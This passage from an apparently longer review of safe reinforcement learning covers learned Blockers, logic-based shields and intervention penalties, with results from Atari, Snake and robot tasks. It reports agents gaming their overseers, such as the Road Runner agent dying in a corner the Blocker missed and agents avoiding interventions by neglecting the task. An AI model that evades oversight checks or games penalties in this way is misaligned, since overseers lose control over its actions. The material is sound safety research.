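| Stochastic policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Deterministic policy | 0.079 | 0 |

A rate of 0.012 is about one attempt in 83 episodes. Switching off learning removed three quarters of these attempts, and the rest disappeared when the policy was also made deterministic. Making the policy deterministic while learning continued increased the attempts. The paper does not explain this increase, but a deterministic policy repeats a mistake every time it reaches the same situation until an update corrects it, whereas a stochastic one sometimes acts differently. Saunders and colleagues also found that after the agent that was still learning had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

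They concluded that the cause was catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an earlier lesson when it trains on new data. ("Catastrophic" here describes the loss of the lesson, not the catastrophes in the games.) Because a network uses the same weights in every situation, an update about returning the ball can also change the probability of moving into the forbidden zone. Normally, new examples would correct this change. But as Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) explain in a shorter version of the paper, once an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, its new experience contains no attempts at the catastrophic action, so it no longer gets the examples that sustained the lesson.

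Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had described the same cycle in agents that learn from a stored memory of past steps. They argue that a large penalty does not help, because nothing discourages the agent from repeating bad episodes once they have dropped out of the memory. The Space Invaders agent had such a memory, which kept its latest million steps. The Pong agent instead used an on-policy algorithm without one and updated its policy every 20 steps.

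Even a memory that never deleted anything would help less and less as it grew. Suppose it held 120 penalised steps, the number of catastrophic actions the overseer labelled in Pong, among 100 million others. If each update drew 32 records at random, the network would train on a penalised one about once in 26,000 updates. A penalty ten times larger would strengthen those rare updates but not make them more frequent.

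The agent can still forget, but the Blocker makes the forgetting harmless. When the agent tries the forbidden action, the Blocker stops it and applies the penalty, and the agent learns again to avoid that action. Without a Blocker, the agent relearns this only by causing a real catastrophe.

Lipton and colleagues proposed keeping the reminders in a separate network. Their "fear model" predicts the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps, and the agent's learning target is reduced by that probability times a weight λ. The fear model trains on separate memories of dangerous and safe states, and half of every batch comes from the dangerous ones, however long ago the agent last saw them. On toy problems, agents with a fear model learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely, while ordinary agents kept returning to them throughout training. The fear penalty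 seemed to make no difference, however, when the window of steps was so short that it covered only states from which a catastrophe was already inevitable.

They also proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an optimal policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in dangerous states, a perfect fear model lowers the average reward per step by at most λ × ε. With λ at 10 and ε at 0.001, the reduction is at most 0.01.

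Another remedy is to protect the weights. In the half-cheetah experiment, Coursey and colleagues found that combining a reward penalty with elastic weight consolidation gave the lowest cost of all the algorithms and the second-lowest forgetting. Standard methods for constrained problems led to more forgetting. However, they measured forgetting by performance on earlier versions of the task, which does not directly show whether the agent remembered the penalty.

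In the Pong test, the agent proposed no catastrophic actions, which is the most informative result for the internalisation hypothesis. The Blocker had none to correct, so the test would have gone the same way without it, provided that it did not block harmless actions either. The penalty had therefore made the policy itself safe, at least in the situations the agent encountered. The result does not show that an agent would stay safe if it kept learning after the Blocker was removed. Pong is also about as favourable a case as one could design, because it has a single hazard in a fixed place and the agent gains nothing from it.

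### The agent that found a gap in the Blocker

In Road Runner, the agent did stand to gain from dying. The player runs from a coyote and loses a life on contact. Agents are known to discover that dying at the right moment makes them repeat part of Level 1, where they score more than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. A Blocker that prevented every death on Level 1 would make this strategy impossible.

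The first serious attempt seemed to work for a long time, with few deaths early in training, but after 16 million frames deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The corner looks different from the rest of the screen, and the Blocker had presumably been trained on too few similar images to detect the danger. The agent could find this strategy without intending to deceive, because it tries many things at random and reinforcement learning reinforces whatever actions lead to reward, including fatal ones that the Blocker misses. Saunders and colleagues compare the process to a random search for adversarial examples, inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

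The penalty did not help, because it came from the same classifier. When the Blocker failed to recognise a death, the agent was neither blocked nor penalised and collected all the extra points.

Saunders and colleagues then reviewed the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker and found mistakes in their own labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, one-fiftieth of the 0.005 rate for an agent without oversight. At that rate, the agent still dies about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

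The strongest form of the internalisation hypothesis predicts that an agent penalised for some dangers will also avoid dangers the filter never flagged. This agent had been penalised for approaching death in many places, but it did not learn to avoid death in the corner, where dying earned reward and the filter did not flag it. One agent that was rewarded for dying can't settle whether the hypothesis is true, but the result shows that such generalisation can't be relied on when the task reward favours the dangerous action.

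### How much labour a Blocker takes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's total time, C, with a simple formula:

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

Here t_human is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic observation. In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophic examples were enough. Multiplying these gives about 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours, of the overseer's time.

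The low figure depends on an agent that makes mistakes constantly. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone and ρ had risen to about 100,000. With an agent this careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching. Harder games can also require long oversight because the agent takes longer to encounter every danger. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching those frames would take a year or more.

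The penalty therefore makes the Blocker harder to train, because as the agent learns to avoid catastrophic actions, examples of them become rare in both the agent's data and the overseer's. One suggestion in the paper is to start with agents that deliberately seek out catastrophes while a human is there to block them.

Even so, the Blocker saved a lot of work. In the 2018 version, Saunders and colleagues report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, while overseeing all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. At the same speed, 5 million frames would take 500 hours, but the reported figures are consistent if each label covers the four frames for which the agent repeats an action.

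### Learned overseers since 2017

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to get more out of each label by collecting labels from an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. In a small grid world with water to avoid, a blocker trained on 1,000 labelled steps from this agent caught every unsafe action in a held-out test set, while one trained on 1,000 steps from an ordinary agent caught 96 per cent. During the rest of training, the planning agent still ended up in the water 22 times despite its blocker, plausibly because it reached situations unlike those in the test set, as also happened in Road Runner. The ordinary agent with its blocker ended up in the water 157 times.

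Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, replaced the human's judgement of actions with a prediction. They labelled states as safe or unsafe, and the agent learned a model of the game to simulate the consequences of its policy. If the simulated risk of a violation was too high, a separately trained cautious policy took over. The agent was not penalised for these interventions. Violations during training fell from 11,726 to 8,579 in the game Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest, based on one training run for each setting. The best score rose in Assault and fell in Seaquest. The method can't protect the agent much early in training because the model of the game is still being learned.

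*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter, a network that corrects unsafe actions, for simulated and real robots. The policy learns from the plain task reward with no safety penalty. The filter learns from a large memory that retains old unsafe and borderline steps, and a cautious backup policy sometimes takes control to supply more varied examples. With a simulated humanoid robot, the filter kept 99.95 per cent of walks clear of protected areas, compared with 80 per cent for a policy trained without a filter, and the task return was only 3 per cent lower.

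In a simple task in which the agent accelerates and brakes along a line, leaving out the backup policy's examples reduced the average share of safe runs from 100 to 84 per cent. The standard deviation was 28 points, which three training runs would give if two stayed at 100 per cent and the third fell to about 52. Forgetting or poor coverage of this kind may therefore go unnoticed in most runs and be severe in one. Like the Pong Blocker, the finished filter worked for a newly trained policy, but Zhang, Singh and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee.

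A filter can also work less well if it is trained only on careful behaviour. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a study of robots that learn from camera images, points out that when a safety estimate is trained on a cautious policy's actions, the training data rarely includes the actions needed for the task, such as dragging a bag across a table. The filter has to evaluate those actions once it is in use.

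Human overseers are inconsistent about when they intervene. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of failing robots five times each and mark when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed by over 10 frames, a third of a second, and 13 per cent of the second operator's differed by more than 3.3 seconds. Their training method subtracts 1 from the reward on the step just before an intervention, so a late reaction penalises the wrong action. They also observed that real robots often returned to bad states even after repeated corrections, which they attribute mainly to overestimated action values. Overestimation is therefore a second possible reason, besides forgetting, why the effect of a penalty may not last.

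*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) examined what an agent learns if its only goal is to avoid interventions. The overseer stopped a simulated spacecraft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. The Atari agents were also trained on the game score, but the Space Invaders agent that hid to the left of its barriers found a similar solution.

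Other recent systems use a learned overseer mainly to save human effort. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an overseer to notice when a robot arm was making no progress and to guide it back to a more promising position. On five real tasks, humans controlled the robot for 14.6 per cent of steps instead of 34.3 per cent, and the success rate rose from 81 to 88 per cent. However, the overseer's judgement was fixed before the robot began to learn, even though the help a robot needs changes as it improves.

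Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, therefore let the overseer learn alongside the robot. In their comparison, humans controlled 0.77 per cent of steps, against 18.8 per cent with the earlier system. A human still stood by to take over in an emergency. The system also withdraws its help at regular intervals to test how the robot performs alone, since success with help doesn't show how much the robot has learned. It lengthens these unassisted periods if the robot does well.

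None of these overseers is guaranteed to catch an unfamiliar danger. Some researchers try to recover such a guarantee by learning the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another and computing the filter from those. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the filter continuously as the agent gathers data, which creates a conflict between staying safe and exploring enough to improve the estimates. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far the estimates could be wrong and builds the filter for the worst case within that range. This filter is safe with high confidence and permits more actions as the number of samples grows.

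## Shields built from logical rules, and a test in the game Snake

The Blocker failed in Road Runner because it had to learn from examples which moves are fatal. Designers who can write down the safety rule and a rough model of the environment can instead calculate which actions to block. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues published a method for building such a shield for reinforcement learning, following a longer version in 2017.

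### From a rule to a shield

The designer first writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". In the water-tank example, the inlet valve must stay in its new position for at least three seconds after every switch, to limit wear. With one step per second, the part of the rule about closing reads:

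G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. Under two more clauses, G(level > 0) and G(level < 100), the tank must never run dry or overflow.

A program translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that follows events step by step and moves to an error state when something breaks the rule. The tank's automaton has six ordinary states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one, two, or at least three seconds.

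The designer also supplies an abstract model of the environment. The tank's model divides the water level into 100 bands of one litre. Each second, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres, a closed valve lets in nothing, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The model contains no probabilities. It also leaves out the heater, although the agent's task is to save heating energy, because the safety rule does not depend on the heater.

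The program then combines the automaton and the model into a game between a controller, which sets the valve, and the environment, which chooses how the water level changes. Each combination of one of the 6 valve states and one of the 100 water levels is a position. Two more positions represent a broken rule and behaviour that the model excludes, for a total of 602. Solving the game means finding every position from which the controller can obey the rule for ever, whatever the environment does.

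The search works backwards. Suppose the valve has been closed for two seconds and the level is between 1 and 2 litres. Opening the valve now would break the three-second rule, and keeping it closed may let the level fall below 1 litre, which the model treats as dry. The controller can't be sure of avoiding a violation, so the search counts this position as lost.

One second earlier, the valve had been closed for one second and the level may have been between 2 and 3 litres. Opening it would break the rule, and keeping it closed may lead to the lost position, so this position is lost too. Another second earlier, the valve was open and the level was between 3 and 4 litres. Closing it may lead to a lost position, but leaving it open is safe because at least as much water flows in as out. The shield must therefore forbid "close" and allow "open" here. The same search at the top of the tank gives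 the limit of 93 litres for opening the valve.

The one-litre bands make the shield slightly too cautious. At 3.5 litres, the tank would still hold at least half a litre after three seconds with the valve closed, but the model puts 3.5 litres in the same band as 3.

As the agent runs, the shield tracks the current position in the game. It allows a proposed action if every position the action might lead to is winnable, and otherwise substitutes a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. The safety guarantee no longer holds if the real environment departs from the model, because any such departure counts as a win for the controller in the game. Computing the shield took less than a second for the tank and less than seven seconds for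 a small maze.

### Punishing or crediting an unsafe proposal

The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues describe can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, which is action masking, or correct the agent's choice afterwards. In the second arrangement, the agent can rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the agent always learns from the executed action and its reward. It can also learn from the unsafe action it proposed, by assigning that action either a negative reward or the reward that the safe action earned.

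If the agent attributes the outcome to the unsafe action it proposed instead of the safe one that replaced it, the values of the two actions converge, as those of "step" and "stop" did at the ledge. The final policy may then include unsafe actions whose consequences the agent has never experienced. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore conclude that the shield must stay on after training.

The shield stays on even if the agent is punished for proposing unsafe actions, because punishment doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid them. In a rarely visited state, for example, the agent may never have proposed a particular unsafe action and so never have been punished for it.

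The paper also shows that learning algorithms keep their convergence guarantees when a shield is added. The shield and the environment together behave like one ordinary environment, provided that the rule for choosing substitute actions doesn't change over time. However, the agent converges to the best policy for the shielded environment, which may be a poor policy without the shield.

The shielded agents never broke a safety rule in the experiments, and most of them also learned faster. In a maze modelled on Pac-Man, the shielded agent cleared the board from the first episode. A shielded simulated car learned to drive round a block without ever hitting a wall, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, all agents found the optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In the Atari game Seaquest, which appears only in the 2017 version,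 the shield did not change the agent's performance.

Penalising the agent when the shield corrected its proposed actions had mixed effects. In a 9-by-9 grid, a shielded agent that ranked three actions and received the penalty learned faster than unshielded agents. In a larger grid with a moving obstacle, the only agent to find the best path ranked three actions and received no penalty. The penalised agents settled on worse paths. The reward curves seem to leave out the correction penalties, since only the unshielded agents' curves fall below zero.

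None of these experiments switched the shield off after training, so they do not test whether the punished agents had become safe.

### The informed shield in Snake

Könighofer and colleagues ran that test in a two-player version of the game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by making the other snake crash into it. If the two heads collide, the game is a tie. The learning agent played against a previously trained agent.

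Because the opponent's moves are uncertain, the shield calculates the probability of a collision. While the agent's snake travels along a corridor, the shield checks each exit from the next crossing and blocks those where the risk of a collision within a fixed number of steps exceeds a threshold λ. If every exit exceeds the threshold, it leaves only the safest one open. A λ of 0.01 makes the shield strict, while at 0.5 it blocks an exit only if a collision is more likely than not. Looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the slowest case.

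A plain shield masks the blocked exits, so the agent learns nothing about them. Whenever the agent reaches a crossing with blocked exits, an "informed" shield also gives it a reward of −100 for each one. The agent receives these penalties even for exits it did not propose, so they occur more often than ordinary intervention penalties would.

The researchers trained agents for 270,000 steps, using Q-learning with a neural network. They compared training without a shield, with a plain shield at λ = 0.01, and with informed shields at 0.01 and 0.5. They also used two reward schemes. A cautious agent earned 30 for an apple and 100 for winning by eating apples, and lost 100 for a defeat or a tie. A risk-seeking agent earned 10 for an apple and 100 for any win, and lost 50 for a tie and 100 for a defeat. The second scheme encouraged the agent to go close to the other snake and cut it off.

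During training, all the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded ones. The researchers then ran each risk-seeking policy for 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

| Training of the risk-seeking agent | Wins, shield off | Average reward, shield off | Wins, shield on | Average reward, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.13 | 913 | 95.97 |
| Plain shield, λ = 0.01 | 698 | 39.06 | 906 | 93.26 |
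| Informed shield, λ = 0.01 | 776 | 60.28 | 919 | 97.50 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.5 | 741 | 45.05 | 925 | 96.89 |

The average rewards evidently exclude the informed shield's penalties, because a single blocked exit per game would have lowered them by 100.

With the shield off, the agent trained behind a plain shield won 172 fewer games than the agent trained without one. Adding −100 penalties recovered 78 of those wins at the strict threshold and 43 at the permissive one. The agent therefore learned something from the penalties that lasted after the shield was removed, but it still won fewer games than the agent trained without one.

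Wins measure safety only indirectly, because a snake can also lose when its opponent eats faster. With the strict shield, the agent lost only in this way. The difference between the two columns of wins is therefore a rough estimate of how many games the agent lost through collisions. It is 43 for the agent trained without a shield, 208 after plain shielding, and 143 and 184 after informed shielding. The estimate is rough because the shield also changes the rest of the game.

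The standard error of each win count with the shield off is between 10 and 15 games. The 94-game gap between unshielded training and the better informed shield is far too large to be chance variation between games. The 35-game gap between the two informed shields could be chance, as could the differences with the shield on. The table has only one policy per training method, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs.

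Results from the cautious agent partly confirm this. Every 10,000 training steps, the researchers ran its current policy for 1,000 games without a shield. Policies trained without a shield had fewer collisions than those trained with one. Training with a strict informed shield led to markedly fewer collisions than training with a plain one, but the agent did not learn to avoid collisions when trained with either the permissive informed shield or the plain one.

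### Distant penalties or missing collisions

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties may have come too long before the danger. An informed shield penalises the choice of an exit that could lead to a collision several steps later, whereas an unshielded agent receives its penalty for the move that ends in the crash. The link between a crash and the move before it is easy to see on the screen, but the danger of an exit depends on where the opponent might go. The penalty is also constant, so an exit with a 2 per cent risk of collision receives the same penalty as one where a collision is certain.

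Distance may not be the main cause. The unshielded agent must also learn which exits are dangerous, and it can only do this by passing the crash penalty back through its value estimates, one step at a time. The informed shield gives a warning at the crossing itself, which should make the learning easier.

Comparing the two thresholds gives a weak test of whether distance from the crash is the main problem. A permissive shield penalises only exits where a collision is more likely than not, and these will tend to be closer to the crash than exits with a 2 per cent risk. If distance were the main problem, agents should have learned better with the permissive shield. Instead, the cautious agent did worse with it and the risk-seeking agent did no better. But the permissive shield also penalised fewer exits, which could have outweighed any advantage from their being closer to the crash.

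An alternative explanation is that agents behind a strict shield never experience a collision and rarely encounter the situations just before one, when a quick turn might still save the snake. With the shield off, one bad choice can put the snake in such an unfamiliar situation.

The lack of collisions also affects which strategy works best. The researchers observed that the risk-seeking agents trained with shields concentrated on cutting off the opponent instead of eating apples and keeping their distance. Approaching another snake is much less dangerous when a shield blocks the fatal exits at the last moment. The −100 penalties do little to discourage this, because Q-learning values a crossing by its best exit, so a penalty on one exit does not make the agent more reluctant to reach the crossing if another exit has a high value.

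The permissive shield allowed exits with up to a 50% chance of a collision, so the agent trained behind it probably crashed sometimes. Yet without the shield, that agent did no better than the one trained behind the strict informed shield. This suggests that a lack of collisions in training is not the whole explanation, although the smaller number of penalised exits may again have offset any benefit from the collisions.

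The experiment can't separate these explanations, because moving from unshielded to informed training simultaneously changes when the penalty arrives, whether collisions happen, which positions the agent visits and which strategy earns the most reward. It would have helped to train a fifth agent that received −100 for every exit the shield would have blocked but could still take those exits and crash. If it played as well as the ordinary unshielded agent, early penalties would be harmless and the missing collisions a more likely cause. If it played as badly as the informed agents, the researchers' explanation would gain support.

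### Removing the shield gradually

Letting some unsafe actions through before training ends is another way to test the role of missing collisions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* did this in six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the policy's probabilities directly. For the first 1,000 episodes, a shield masked unsafe actions. The study then either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. As the probability fell, the agent could take more unsafe actions and receive the real negative rewards.

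| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The counts are averages over the six tasks, with at most one violation per episode. An agent whose shield was suddenly removed still had half as many violations after learning as an agent that never had one. In Snake, shielded training had the opposite effect. One likely reason is that these agents kept learning after the shield was gone, while the Snake agents went straight to the test. The grid tasks also gave rewards so rarely that unshielded agents often failed to learn them. In one task, an unshielded agent acting at random reached the goal about 1 per cent of the time.

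The gradual removal worked much better, which suggests that some real experience of unsafe actions is useful. The amount of experience does not explain the result, because the agents that lost the shield suddenly had 1,867 violations to learn from and were still far less safe than the agents that lost it gradually, which had 27. Agents may learn more from mistakes that interrupt a policy that already works. The violation counts also depend on how quickly the shield was removed, since a shield that stayed on for most of the training would keep the count low whatever the agent had learned.

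### Shielding tools and experiments in 2026

Computing a shield used to require specialised software that didn't fit easily into ordinary training programs. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents TempestPy, a Python library that computes a shield from a model, a one-line safety property and a risk threshold. TempestPy also writes the model automatically for a set of grid worlds called MiniGridSafe. It lists every state individually, which limits it to small environments.

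In one of these grids, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. In results averaged over five runs, unshielded PPO agents learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Agents with shields set to risk thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent fell in only a few times.

Shields of this type check the risk of each decision separately, so small risks can add up. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which an agent may take a risky action once without exceeding its overall risk limit. A shield that checks only whether the agent could still behave safely afterwards would allow the same action at every step.

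Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this problem with a budget for the total probability of a violation. Suppose the remaining budget is 10 per cent and an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. The agent may carry a budget of 20 per cent into one state and zero into the other, because the average is still 10 per cent. Each state's budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state. The researchers prove that, for the worst case their model allows, this shield permits every policy that respects the overall limit and no others.

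*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compared shields against penalties for violations in five simulated environments, repeating each experiment 100 times. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a risk of an accident. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. The rewards below evidently exclude the violation penalty, since the agent that commits a violation in almost every episode has the highest reward.

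| Agent | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, no shield | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield from a learned model | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The unshielded agents had a strong penalty and plenty of violations to learn from, but they remained unsafe because, according to the study, more frequent positive rewards outweighed the penalties. Experience of accidents therefore doesn't make an agent safe if unsafe behaviour still earns more reward. Shielding did not improve safety in every task. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, the shielded agent was unsafe in 8.3 per cent of episodes, compared with 7.3 per cent for the unshielded agent.

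A shield can also fail if it checks too few steps ahead. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the crossroads shield let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1 per cent of episodes were again unsafe. With a horizon of 100 steps, no episodes were unsafe.

During training, the adaptively shielded agents chose a random action 5 per cent of the time, even if the shield would have blocked it. Agents whose random choices were limited to permitted actions missed better routes in two of the five environments, because an early, inaccurate shield can block harmless actions.

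## A benchmark of replacement, projection and masking

The Snake experiment tested only one way of correcting actions, so it can't show whether the agent would have learned more from another. Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on the same tasks with the same safety check. They also varied the learning tuple separately, so their benchmark is a fairly clean test of whether an intervention penalty changes what an agent proposes. In the final version of their paper, published in 2023, replacement performed best on average, and adding a penalty improved both replacement and projection.

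### Two balancing tasks

The first task is to keep an inverted pendulum upright, and the second is to stabilise a simulated quadrotor drone that moves only in a vertical plane. The researchers used five learning algorithms, including PPO and three off-policy ones: deep Q-networks, twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) and soft actor-critic (SAC). They repeated each training run with ten random seeds.

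All the filters rely on a set of safe states computed from a model of the system. The idea is the same as for the water tank, applied to continuous positions and speeds and to any disturbance within assumed limits. Whether a state belongs to the set depends on speed as well as position. A tilted pendulum that is falling fast may be beyond what its motor can stop, even if it may be recoverable at the same angle when swinging back towards the vertical.

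Only the agents without filters violated the safety requirement. The filters used an accurate model of the simulation, so the lack of violations with filters mainly confirms that the software worked.

### How each correction changes exploration

The filters accept the same actions but give the agent different experience. Suppose a drone near a ceiling can choose any thrust adjustment from −1 to 1, and the filter accepts anything up to 0.2. The agent is untrained and proposes adjustments uniformly at random, so the filter rejects 40 per cent of its proposals. The task reward is 1 − a², where a is the executed adjustment, so the best choice is no adjustment.

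| Method | Executed actions between 0.1 and 0.2 | Average task reward after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 8.3% | 0.72 |
| Fail-safe replacement, always −0.5 | 5% | 0.75 |
| Projection | 45% | 0.96 |
| Masking | 8.3% | no corrections |

Random replacement spreads the rejected 40 per cent of actions evenly over the safe range, so the agent tries actions it might not have proposed for a long time. Fail-safe replacement changes them all to one action. Projection changes them all to 0.2, the limit of what is allowed, so the agent learns a lot about flying at that limit and less about everything else.

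Masking a continuous action rescales the policy's whole output range to fit the safe range. Here a policy output of 0 becomes an adjustment of −0.4, and an output of 1 becomes 0.2. The agent explores the safe range evenly, but it must learn that the same output has a different effect when the safe range changes.

Replacement may have done well partly because being corrected at random is a mild punishment in itself, even without an explicit penalty. In the table, an agent that proposes an unsafe action gets 0.28 less than the best possible reward under random replacement, but only 0.04 less under projection. If the ideal adjustment were 0.5, projection would even give the agent the best safe action every time it proposed an unsafe one.

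### Which action to record

Krasowski and colleagues compared the four learning tuples by their returns, excluding penalties. For both replacement and projection, the penalised tuple, which penalises agents for relying on the protection, gave the highest return and the lowest intervention rate. Its return was also higher than the average for the unprotected agents, so the protection did not reduce performance in these tasks.

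Recording the executed action helped projection on average but made replacement worse. The drone example offers a likely explanation. With the naive tuple and random replacement, the agent records an average reward of 0.72 for an unsafe proposal and learns to prefer an adjustment near 0, which earns almost 1. If it records the executed action instead, it no longer learns this from the replacements and, as at the ledge, may keep proposing an unsafe action whose value it overestimates.

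With projection, the lost lesson was worth only 0.04. The executed action is as close to the agent's choice as safety permits, so recording it gives the agent an accurate value for an action it is likely to use. The naive tuple instead assigns the outcome of that one action to every proposal beyond the limit. This problem is called action aliasing, and Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) trace the difficulties of projection to it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

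On the quadrotor, recording the executed action improved projection with the off-policy algorithms TD3 and SAC but not with PPO, a difference the average does not show. PPO treats every recorded action as a sample from its own policy.

A short calculation shows what goes wrong. Suppose the policy draws its adjustment from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. When an action turns out better than expected, a policy-gradient algorithm moves the mean towards it, with a strength proportional to

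(a − mean) / (standard deviation)²

An action one standard deviation above the mean gives 0.2 / 0.04 = 5. A random substitute from the safe range averages −0.4, which gives −22.5, so one substitute can move the policy 4.5 times as far as a typical action sampled from the policy. A projected action of 0.2 gives −7.5, or 1.5 times as far.

The direction of these updates matters as well as their size. If the algorithm slightly overestimates how good every action was, its own actions push the mean up about as often as down, so the errors cancel, but the executed substitutes nearly all lie on the same side of the mean, so their errors accumulate. An underestimate would push the policy further into the unsafe range. Projection reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, which fits the result for PPO.

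Storing both records for each correction worked less well than storing only the penalised one. This is unsurprising, at least for PPO, because one of the two records contains an action that the policy did not choose.

### Random or fail-safe substitutes

Krasowski and colleagues tested replacement with random safe actions and with a fail-safe controller. A fail-safe controller supplies a substitute immediately, but one must exist for the system. Random replacement needs no controller design, but the filter must draw candidate actions and check them until it finds a safe one. If 5 per cent of actions are safe, ten independent draws will all be unsafe about 60 per cent of the time, and fifty draws about 8 per cent of the time. A filter that limits the number of draws therefore needs a fallback.

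The choice of substitute also affects what the agent learns. A fail-safe controller replaces every unsafe action proposed in a given state with the same action, so the agent sees consistent outcomes from its unsafe proposals there. Random substitutes make those outcomes noisier but show the agent more of the safe actions.

A good fail-safe controller creates another problem in a balancing task because, unlike random substitute actions, it steers the pendulum back from the edge of the safe set, which is a large part of the task. An agent that hasn't yet learned to balance might get more reward by proposing unsafe actions and letting the controller take over, even if it receives a small penalty each time.

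### Why the penalty cost so little

Krasowski and colleagues describe the penalty in the benchmark as a constant but don't give its value, so readers can't compare it with the task reward or tell from the paper how much a different value would have mattered.

A second study with some of the same authors suggests that the size of the penalty can matter a great deal. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) trained a PPO agent behind a filter in Point-Button, a simulated task in which a small robot has to reach the correct button while avoiding moving obstacles. They subtracted a constant from the reward whenever the filter intervened. A penalty of 0.01 did not change the number of interventions. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent learned to put avoiding interventions ahead of everything else, including the task. They concluded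 that a fixed penalty needs careful tuning by hand and often either changes nothing or ruins performance.

The two findings are compatible because safety and performance conflict more in some tasks than in others. An upright pendulum is both successful and far from the edge of the safe set, so an agent that avoids interventions also gets better at its task. A robot that has to reach a button among moving obstacles must go near the obstacles. The easiest way for it to avoid interventions is to keep its distance, but then it presses few buttons.

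The drone example makes the conflict measurable. Suppose the filter uses projection and the policy's adjustments vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.1. The filter then rejects half the proposals from a policy centred on the limit of 0.2, but only 2.3 per cent of those from a policy centred on 0. When the ideal adjustment is 0, the agent should centre its policy there anyway, so the penalty does not conflict with the task reward.

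Now suppose that the ideal adjustment is 0.2 and that the task reward falls with the square of the distance from it. Moving the centre of the policy from 0.2 to 0 lowers the task reward by about 0.045 and avoids 0.477 interventions per step. The agent therefore gains by moving to 0 if the penalty per intervention exceeds about 0.09. A smaller penalty would make it move less far. In this case, any move away from the limit reduces performance, a trade-off that the balancing tasks barely test.

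Krasowski and colleagues warn that an agent may game the penalty. It maximises the penalised reward, and behaviour that avoids triggering the filter may not be what the designer wanted. The spacecraft in the experiment by Pronovost and colleagues, which avoided interventions by never landing, is an extreme case because it had no reward other than the penalty. In Point-Button, the agent also had a task reward, but a penalty of 0.1 still made it neglect the task.

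Larger systems would also be a harder test of the filter. The benchmark's tasks have few dimensions and a known model, so the researchers could compute a set of safe states in advance. A robot in a crowded workshop has neither advantage. If its filter had to use a much more cautious set, the filter would reject many harmless actions, and a penalty would teach the agent to avoid those too.

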